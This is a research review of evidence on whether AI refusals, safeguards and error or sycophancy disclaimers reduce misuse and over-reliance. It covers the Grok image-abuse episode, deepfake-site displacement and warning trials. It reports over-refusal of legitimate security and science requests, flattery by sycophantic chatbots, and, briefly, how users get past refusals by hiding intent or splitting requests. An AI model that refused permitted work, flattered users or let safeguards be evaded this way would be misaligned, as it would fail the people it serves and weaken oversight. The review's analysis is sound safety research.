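A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect with the safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues estimate this by treating safeguards as a delay. The estimate is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

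To measure how long the safeguards delay an attacker, experts write a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long paid red-teamers take to get a given number of answers past the safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose each time the developer banned their account.

An uplift model then turns this delay into a level of risk:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

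A novice's chance of success depends on how long they keep working. The risk that a protected system adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. If a novice would reach some stage of the work after 30 days with an unprotected system, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, they reach that stage after 60 days.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten novices a year each spend 60 days on an attempt, and that 1% of attempts would succeed without AI. With an unprotected AI system, 2% would succeed after 30 days and 5% after 60. If getting past the safeguards takes 30 days, each novice has 30 days left, and 2% succeed. The protected system therefore adds one percentage point to the success rate, compared with four for an unprotected system. Across ten attempts, one point is 0.1 extra successes a year. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the system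 adds $100 million of expected harm a year, which the developer compares with its limit.

Now suppose the novices persist for 90 days, by which time 2% would succeed without AI. The safeguards take up 30 of those days, leaving 60, which is enough for 5% to succeed with AI. The system now raises their success rate by three percentage points, and the expected harm from it triples to $300 million a year. Only the estimate of the novices' persistence has changed, since the safeguards are as strong as before and the red-teamers' results are the same.

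Most of the inputs to this calculation are judgements:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measurement with red-teamers, then extrapolation |
| Time lost to account bans | Measurement, with expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with unprotected AI | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model |
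| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| How long novices persist | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |

Uplift trials could provide better evidence for some of these judgements. A trial like Hong and colleagues' uses its internet group to estimate the chance of success without AI, and its AI group to estimate the chance with AI that has no filters. But their interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is too wide to show whether AI added any risk. A trial with paid volunteers also cannot show how long a real attacker would persist.

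Clymer and colleagues expect new ways past the safeguards to appear after release, so they want the developer to keep testing and to correct any problem within a month. In a simulation with example values, they suppose that someone publishes a method that defeats every safeguard at once. Novices need time to finish their attempts, so the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, and a correction within a month would be fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that someone could cause within days.

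They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and argue that it is generally more useful than no model. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but say that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Two of the assumptions concern how people respond to a refusal. The model holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out anyone who gives up the whole plan when the AI system first refuses, which understates the effect of refusals. It also assumes that novices work their way past the safeguards and never switch to a different AI system, which overstates that effect.

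## What happens to misuse when an AI system starts refusing?

The effect of refusals depends on how many refused users give up and how many switch to another AI system. A developer could measure part of this by switching off refusals for a random half of its users. But this would help those people misuse the system, and the developer still would not see what the other half did elsewhere. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a company that changed its rules for everyone, a website that closed, and search engines that block illegal searches.

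### Grok and the undressing requests

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. A user on X can reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same public thread. xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, and by the end of the month users were asking it to undress women and children in real photos. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

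*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters had AI models check 525,000 of the images and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 65%, or just over three million, were sexualised. Its figure also includes images of men and children, and of people in underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

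On 8 January, X limited Grok image creation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, compares samples of Grok's images from before and after the change. Around half of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Since Grok was also producing fewer images, the number of such pictures on X must have fallen by a larger proportion than the share did.

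This is a natural experiment, but it can't isolate the effect of refusals. The later sample covers the day of X's second announcement and the day before, so the new refusals explain the fall only if X introduced them before announcing them. The paywall came earlier, but it differs from a refusal because users have to pay and their accounts are tied to a payment. In the same week, California and Britain opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The joke Musk had started was two weeks old by then, and some users had probably lost interest. There was no similar platform without restrictions to compare X with.

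The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that the images made there were far more explicit than those Grok produced on X, and included full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding images from Grok's image generator that appeared to show minors. Nobody outside xAI knows how many users moved from X to the app.

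Even if everyone blocked on X switched to the separate Grok app, the restrictions may have prevented some harm. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and spreading a sexualized image of someone used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo of the victim, generating the image, and posting it. Grok on X reduced these to one. People who use the app have to post the image separately, and some will not bother. The restrictions therefore probably spared some women the humiliation of seeing the image under their own posts. They do much less to prevent harm that comes from making the image at all, as with sexual images of children.

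### Abuse that continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public conversations on X from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after both restrictions had taken effect. They sampled about two million conversations and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested. One of the researchers checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without those the share is 2.94%. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6%.

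Users may have adapted their requests to the new rules. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved putting someone in a bikini or other swimwear, which X had specifically restricted, while 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit. Conger and colleagues noticed in January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. But without comparable figures from before the restrictions, we can't tell how many people changed their wording because of a refusal.

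These percentages are based on definitions too different to show that abuse fell from 65% to 3%. A fictional woman in a swimsuit could count in January's samples, but Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person.

| Source | What it measured | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | How many images Grok posted on X up to 8 January, and how many sexualised women | Private use, and everything after the restrictions |
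| AI Forensics | The share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire, before and after the paywall | The total number of images, and whether the people in them were real or had consented |
| Fontana and colleagues | The share of public image conversations that sexualised a real person on request, after both restrictions | Refused requests, deleted posts, private use, and the period before the restrictions |

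None of these sources counts the victims or the people who saw or reshared the images. Together, they make it very likely that public abuse on X fell a long way in January and certain that it did not stop. They don't show how total abuse changed across X, Grok's app and other companies' tools.

### What happened elsewhere when a deepfake site closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest websites for sharing sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos of real people. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying a critical service provider had withdrawn.

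Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites that host such material: the anonymous message board 4chan and two sites they don't name. Comparing each site before and after would be misleading, because activity may have been rising anyway. They therefore used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the two events:

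1. They counted the weekly posts in each site's section for deepfakes, from November 2024 to September 2025.
2. They collected the same counts for other pornographic sections of the site, which the law and the closure should not have affected.
3. They gave each of these other sections a weight, so that the weighted average matched the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.
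4. They applied the same weights to the 23 weeks after that date. The result is the "synthetic" deepfake section.
5. They subtracted the synthetic count from the real one. The gap is the estimated effect.

Suppose a deepfake section had 1,300 posts a week before the events, while two other sections had 1,000 and 2,000. Weighting the other two sections by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 1,300. If they then grow to 1,100 and 2,200, the method predicts 1,430 posts in the deepfake section. If the deepfake section actually has 2,000, the estimated effect is 570 extra posts. A real analysis has to match the whole series of weeks before the events, which is much harder to do by coincidence.

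To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran the same analysis on each of the other sections, as if the events had targeted it. They compared how far each section drifted from its synthetic version after the events, relative to how well the two had matched before. On Website A, one of the unnamed sites, the deepfake section drifted furthest of the 27 sections compared. If the events had no effect, this would happen by chance about one time in 27, a p-value of 0.037.

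Activity rose on all three sites. Website A's deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts a week over its synthetic version, and 111 contributors who were new or had been inactive for two months. On Website B, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, though the sections for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. On 4chan, the board for adult requests gained 3,294 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

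The results are good evidence that the law and the closure did not reduce deepfakes on these sites, at least in the first five months. They are weaker evidence that the events caused the increase. Website A began to diverge from its synthetic version in mid-March, before either event, perhaps because of a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. An outage took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April. The p-value for 4chan was 0.10, the lowest possible with so few sections to compare. AI image tools were also spreading during 2025, which would increase activity in the deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections.

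Users who left MrDeepfakes probably account for only part of the rise. The site collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average near the end, but much of the growth was probably new activity. The study could not follow users from one site to another.

Closing a website is also only partly like an AI refusal. MrDeepfakes was a community of committed users who shared material and advice. When it closed, they all needed a new site at once and could tell one another where to go. An AI system refuses one person in private, often on a first attempt, and that person can still reword the request. The closure also removed a place to share deepfakes but not the tools for making them. Refused users include many people with only a passing interest, so displacement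 is probably lower among them than among members of a deepfake forum.

### Warnings on illegal searches

Search engines have blocked results and warned users for much longer than chatbots have. In 2013 Google and Microsoft announced that they would remove sexual material involving children from their results and show warnings on some searches for it. IT Pro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* reported that some experts expected little effect because offenders often use the dark web, a part of the internet designed for anonymity.

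A later study by Chad Steel, a professor at George Mason University, found that such searches fell by 67% in a year. SiliconANGLE (2015) reported no change at Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not taken the same measures. If most of the blocked users had moved to Yandex, such searches should have risen there. This is some of the best evidence that many people do not look for the nearest substitute. But they could have gone elsewhere, and the study could not count searches on the dark web. The Independent quotes Steel as saying that the fall began in July 2013, some months before the companies' announcement, so publicity or earlier measures may have contributed. He also warned that people were still using search engines without filters.

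Randomised trials give clearer evidence that a warning can change behaviour. Jeremy Prichard, a criminologist at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built decoy websites that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography or a place to share sexual images. For ethical reasons, the sites never offered illegal material. The researchers randomly sent visitors who tried to enter either straight to the landing page or to a warning first, and recorded how many continued.

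In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, 27% of people who saw no warning turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one. The most effective messages told visitors that the material might be illegal or that their computer's address could be traced. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) describes a trial with 528 people on a site for sharing images. Sixty per cent tried to enter without a warning, 43% after a written warning, and 38% after a warning with an animation. Across the two trials, the warnings stopped about 15% to 37% of the people who would otherwise have gone on. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime prevention programmes, rates the approach as effective.

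People in these trials could ignore the warning and continue, so those who turned back chose to. That makes the trials useful for understanding refusals, because people who choose to stop are less likely to look for another way than people who are blocked. But the researchers could not see whether anyone visited a different site that evening. The warnings also mentioned the law, while a chatbot may say only that it can't help.

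Pornhub, a large pornography site, blocks searches for terms associated with child abuse and warns the users who make them. It began showing these warnings to British users in 2021, and in March 2022 it added reThink, a simple chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a report led by the University of Tasmania, found that these searches declined during the project. Of nearly 2.2 million sessions in which a warning appeared, about 82% had only one warning.

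That 82% is limited evidence of deterrence because there was no comparison group. Some people would have made only one such search anyway, and some of the terms that triggered the warning were ambiguous. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warnings began, but they compared July 2022, when the chatbot was running, with the same month a year earlier and a year later, when it was not. Warnings appeared on 0.080% of searches with the chatbot, compared with 0.101% the year before and 0.088% the year after. Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning by the later date, which makes the last comparison less clear.

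Many of the warned users stayed on the site and watched legal videos instead. This kind of displacement is harmless, and an AI company could aim for something similar. Scanlan and colleagues could not tell how many users went to other websites or the dark web. Few warned users sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website.

Two larger studies tested changes to existing warnings. Google replaced a message about reporting illegal material with one about its consequences and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that received the new message with five where Google filtered results but showed no warning. The change reduced the share of sessions with a repeated search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval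 2.6 to 5.0). This is the new warning's added effect over the old one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger. But people who left Google after seeing the new message also count as having stopped.

On Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, the wording of warnings affected whether people clicked on a link to a self-help programme but had no detectable effect on how often they made banned searches. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 20 million searches, of which 3.1 million triggered a warning. On seven days the site chose the message at random. People shown a neutral message clicked 12.2% of the time, and a message about the harm to children raised the odds of a click by 76%. After Ahmia introduced the new messages, the odds of a search being banned were 0.92 times what they had been before (interval 0.75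 to 1.13).

All of Ahmia's users faced a block and a warning throughout the study, so it can't show the effect of the block itself. Because they had gone to the trouble of using the dark web, they may also be harder to deter than people on an ordinary website. In a separate survey of more than 6,000 people searching for such material, Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) found that three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. That figure combines people who stopped with people who only reflected on their behaviour.

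### Where a refused user can go

When a chatbot refuses a request, the easiest alternative is often to reword the request and ask the same chatbot again. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two versions of a request to find passwords in a company's files, copy them and delete the activity logs. The versions differed only in their introductions. All three models refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other. Anyone can learn to avoid this kind of refusal by not stating their intentions.

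A more skilled user can divide an attack into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues give the example of GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for an attack that used its AI. Anthropic described the case in a threat report, the kind of report AI developers publish about misuse they have detected. These reports can show in detail how people get around refusals, but they are much less useful for measuring displacement, because once a developer bans an account, it can follow the person only if they return and it recognises them.

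Another option is to ask a different company's model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design questions to 19 models, five times each, in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The test also included 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse them. Someone refused by the strictest model can therefore get an answer from a more permissive one within a minute if they think to try, though the answer may not be good enough for their purpose.

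Refusals are even easier to avoid with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can train such a model to refuse, but users can train it further until it no longer does. Once they run it on their own computers, there is no outside filter to block requests and no account to ban. This is already happening with sexual deepfakes. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found many image models for depicting people without their consent on two popular download sites.

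For tasks that need the most capable AI, refusals are still useful as long as open models are worse, because the refused user gets weaker help or needs more time. This protection shrinks as open models improve, even if the developer's refusals work as well as ever. To find out what its refusals prevent, a developer would need to repeat its uplift trials, comparing its model with the best open model as well as with a search engine.

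### The people refused by mistake

Refusals also stop people with good reasons for asking. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests to AI models from students defending computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The refusal rates were highest for some of the most important tasks, at 43.8% for strengthening a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The models never refused to help with reading logs.

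The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests that explained that the work was authorised, but when the researchers removed the explanation from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some suspicion is reasonable, because attackers also claim to have permission. But together with Linder and colleagues' example, this suggests that people who say little about what they are doing are less likely to be refused, which helps attackers more than honest users.

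The models behind these figures date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The paper's 12.2% includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as outright refusals alone. A refusal rate is a surrogate outcome for legitimate users too, because it doesn't measure how much a refusal harms them. A student who rewords the question and gets an answer has lost only a minute, but someone whose employer allows only one AI system, or an automated program that can't reword its request, may lose much more.

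RefusalBench shows that refusing more often does not necessarily make a model safer. Its prompts come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. A well-calibrated model should refuse rarely for the human protein and more often for the toxin. Weidener and colleagues scored models with Youden's J, which is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or nothing.

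Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskier prompts. But even the questions about toxins could come from legitimate researchers, so the score measures how well a model separates topics, which is only a rough guide to how well it separates legitimate users from malicious ones.

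Refusing legitimate requests matters more when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers. A model refuses 90 of those, and 70% of the refused attackers find the same help elsewhere, so it prevents 27 attempts. If it also refuses 12.2% of the legitimate requests, as in the competition, it turns away about 12,200 of them, or roughly 450 for every attempt it prevents. This could still be worthwhile if each attempt would have shut down a hospital, but not if most would have failed anyway.

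### Friction

Defenders of refusals can reply that a safeguard does not have to stop everyone. A refusal may stop people who act on impulse or out of curiosity, just as a lock keeps out people who would try the handle but would not break a window.

The evidence supports this for sexual images and illegal searches. Prichard's warnings turned people back even though they could have continued with a click. The start of the Grok episode suggests that making misuse easier also increases it. Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, yet the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold in nine days after Musk showed how easy it was. The publicity must have contributed, and many of the images were harmless. But if everyone who wanted such pictures had already been getting them elsewhere, an easier tool would not have created so many new victims so quickly.

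Friction works less well on the people who remain. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56.2% of the cases. Nine users made 20.3% of them. If a further obstacle had stopped every user who appeared once, more than half of the abuse would have continued. Repeat users' true share is probably higher, because the researchers sampled only some of Grok's conversations and would have missed many repetitions. Banning repeat users' accounts may achieve more than refusing one request at a time, unless they open new accounts.

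How much harm refusals prevent depends on who is causing it. When thousands of people each cause some harm on a whim, as on X, stopping the casual ones prevents much of it. Linder and colleagues argue that in hacking, a few highly capable attackers often account for much of the risk, and these are the people most able to split up a request or run their own model. Making a biological weapon would take months of work, so someone who gives up at the first refusal would probably never have finished. Refusals could still stop a determined novice who depends on the AI's help, but only while the novice can't find another model that is good enough and doesn't refuse.

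## Do warnings that an AI may be wrong change what people do?

A disclaimer adds a notice that the AI system's answer may be wrong but still shows the answer, whereas with a refusal the system gives no answer. Any benefit from a disclaimer therefore depends on what the user does with the notice.

### Noticing, trusting and acting

A disclaimer can have three effects that are easy to confuse: users notice it, trust the AI system less, and act differently. Each can happen without the next. For example, a traveller might see the disclaimer under a chatbot's answer about a train time, agree that chatbots make mistakes, and still leave for the station without checking the time.

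Many people don't notice these warnings. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which people read a short nutrition text with a note that AI had written it. Only about 42% reported afterwards that the text had mentioned a source. The note was an AI label, not a warning about errors, but readers can overlook either.

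The later steps are harder to observe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by an AI system. The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can check an answer and still miss the error.

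All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a warning fails in a study that measures only reliance, researchers can't tell whether people overlooked it or took it seriously and then failed to find the mistake. These problems would need different remedies, since a larger typeface might help people notice the warning but wouldn't help them find the mistake.

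### Right and wrong advice

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. People rely on AI appropriately when they follow correct advice and keep to their own judgement when the advice is wrong.

| | The user follows the advice | The user keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
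| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A warning could reduce over-reliance by making people ignore more of an AI's advice, whether right or wrong. They would then make fewer mistakes from following the AI, but they would also miss some good advice. To show that a warning makes people more discerning, an experiment has to include both right and wrong advice and measure how often people follow each.

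### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran such an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, an entrance test for law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans two glass jars held. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers prepared the advice beforehand, and about half of it was wrong on the logic questions.

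They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the advice:

- Plain advice gave an answer and an explanation.
- The disclaimer version added a sentence at the end, reminding people to verify the information because the model might not know their full context.
- The highlighted version marked in pink or red the words that the model had been less certain about when it generated them.
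- The implicit version gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so participants had to work it out.

Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since otherwise there was nothing to decide. The results for the logic questions were:

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
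| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means people followed wrong advice as often as right advice. With plain advice, participants did only slightly better. All three changes made them follow wrong advice less. Highlighting and the implicit answer also seem to have made them follow right advice less, although those decreases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio.

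There was no such success in the estimation task. Estimates can move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues used several definitions of following it. When they counted anyone who moved more than halfway as following the advice, 74% of people who saw the disclaimer followed helpful advice, compared with 80% of those who saw plain advice. For unhelpful advice, the figures were 53% and 61%. A warning that made people slightly more cautious about all advice would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. No version significantly improved the ratio under any definition.

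Even the result on the logic questions is fairly weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.04, and the study's main results include 36 comparisons with plain advice. If none of the changes had an effect, you would expect about two of those comparisons to reach significance by chance. Participants who saw the disclaimer also didn't end up with significantly more correct answers than those who saw plain advice.

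The disclaimer may have had a second benefit. On the logic questions, across all four versions, participants' confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice. But among people who followed the advice after seeing the disclaimer, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong. People who are less sure of a wrong answer may be more willing to correct it later.

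These participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may fade with repetition, a pattern researchers call alarm fatigue. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. The experiment also made everyone attempt the question before seeing the advice, a step that encourages critical thinking and that many chatbot users skip.

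### When caution costs more than it saves

The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time, far more often than a good chatbot is on most everyday questions. The error rate affects whether relying less on AI advice in general is worthwhile.

Suppose an AI system disagrees with its users' first answers 100 times and is right in 50 of those cases. At the rates in the table, users with plain advice would follow 33 pieces of right advice and 28 of wrong advice. With highlighting, they would follow 26 pieces of right advice and 19 of wrong advice. Highlighting would prevent nine bad decisions but also seven good ones.

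If the system is instead right in 90 of the 100 cases, and people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, highlighting would prevent about two bad decisions and about 13 good ones. That could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice might kill someone while ignoring right advice wastes a few minutes. But for ordinary questions, a measure that makes people rely less on both right and wrong advice does more harm as AI systems become more accurate.

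People can lose good advice in ways other than under-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation. A warning that makes people discount what they read would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

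### Warnings about flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users even when the users are wrong. Users may find a flattering answer harder to discount than a wrong answer about a jar of beans. Legislators have begun to consider warning labels as protection against such harms, especially for minors.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each participant had been in a dispute similar to one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. They discussed their own dispute over eight messages with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

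The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no banner, and the second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third saw a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence saying that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed above the chat throughout the conversation.

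Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they thought they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table compares each of the two explicit warnings with no banner, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

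| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

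The effects on trust, objectivity and future use were statistically significant, but the effects on people's views of their own conflict were not. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome.

Ibrahim and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.15 or more, the smallest effect of interest they had chosen in advance. If a warning improved scores by that small amount, a randomly chosen person who saw it would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

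The researchers also decided beforehand to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect on people's views of their conflict only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15. For the explicit warnings, this standard ruled out a meaningful effect in only one of four comparisons, that of the longer warning on willingness to repair. The intervals for belief in being right extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, and the interval for the shorter warning on willingness to repair extends to 0.17.

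The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its data support. The experiment rules out large effects on people's views of their own conflicts but not small ones. The estimates for belief in being right, −0.08 and −0.09, are close to the −0.11 for trust in performance, so the contrast between changed perceptions and unchanged influence is weaker than it first appears. But nothing in the results suggests that a banner is a strong defence against flattery.

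All four groups talked to the same sycophantic chatbot. Earlier experiments had found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts, but this experiment had no group that used an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much of that influence a warning removed. It also measured what people said they should do, not whether they apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the weak effects. Warnings may change people's deliberate judgements of a chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them, so a general warning doesn't seem to apply to them. Warnings may also give people a false sense that they understand the system, which earlier research has linked to greater reliance.

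The experiment gives some support to the explanation about feelings, because people who saw the explicit warnings felt about as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner. It did not test whether people thought the warnings applied to them or whether the warnings gave them false confidence.

### Distrust without resistance

Other experiments also suggest that people can distrust AI and still follow it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", much like the notice chatbots commonly display. The warning did not significantly change how they took its advice. This is notable because medical students have some knowledge to check a diagnosis against, which most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom lack.

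The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce how much specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning. Like the sycophancy warnings, this one changed people's opinion of the source more clearly than their response to what the source said.

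Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested the link between trust and action without using a warning, in three experiments with more than 1,250 people (Antipov, 2026, *Ненавидите нейросети?*). Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from a human or an AI at random, and could change the amount. Their decisions affected how much real money they gained or lost.

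Participants adjusted their investments about as much after AI advice as after human advice. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they responded no less to the AI's advice when they received it. The researchers suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to how useful a particular recommendation seems.

If distrust does not make people resist advice, a disclaimer that works by lowering trust may have little effect on their decisions. But this evidence is indirect, because Musso and Kappes compared people who already differed in how much they trusted AI, and a warning at the moment of decision might work differently from long-standing distrust. They also did not examine whether the advice was good, so following it was not necessarily over-reliance.

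Another investment experiment did use bad advice and added a reason to distrust it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better fund fell by almost 30 points.

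Some participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank that could profit from their choice. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), where the researchers work, this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. The disclosure was more specific than a notice that AI can make mistakes, because it told people the bank had a motive to sway them. So a general notice seems unlikely to do much better in a similar decision, although people might be more careful with their own savings than with a fictional investment.

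### Helping people find the error

A general warning that a chatbot may be wrong appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. A user who took it entirely seriously would have to check every answer, and would then gain little from asking the chatbot.

Links to sources do better, because they make a particular answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI model. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

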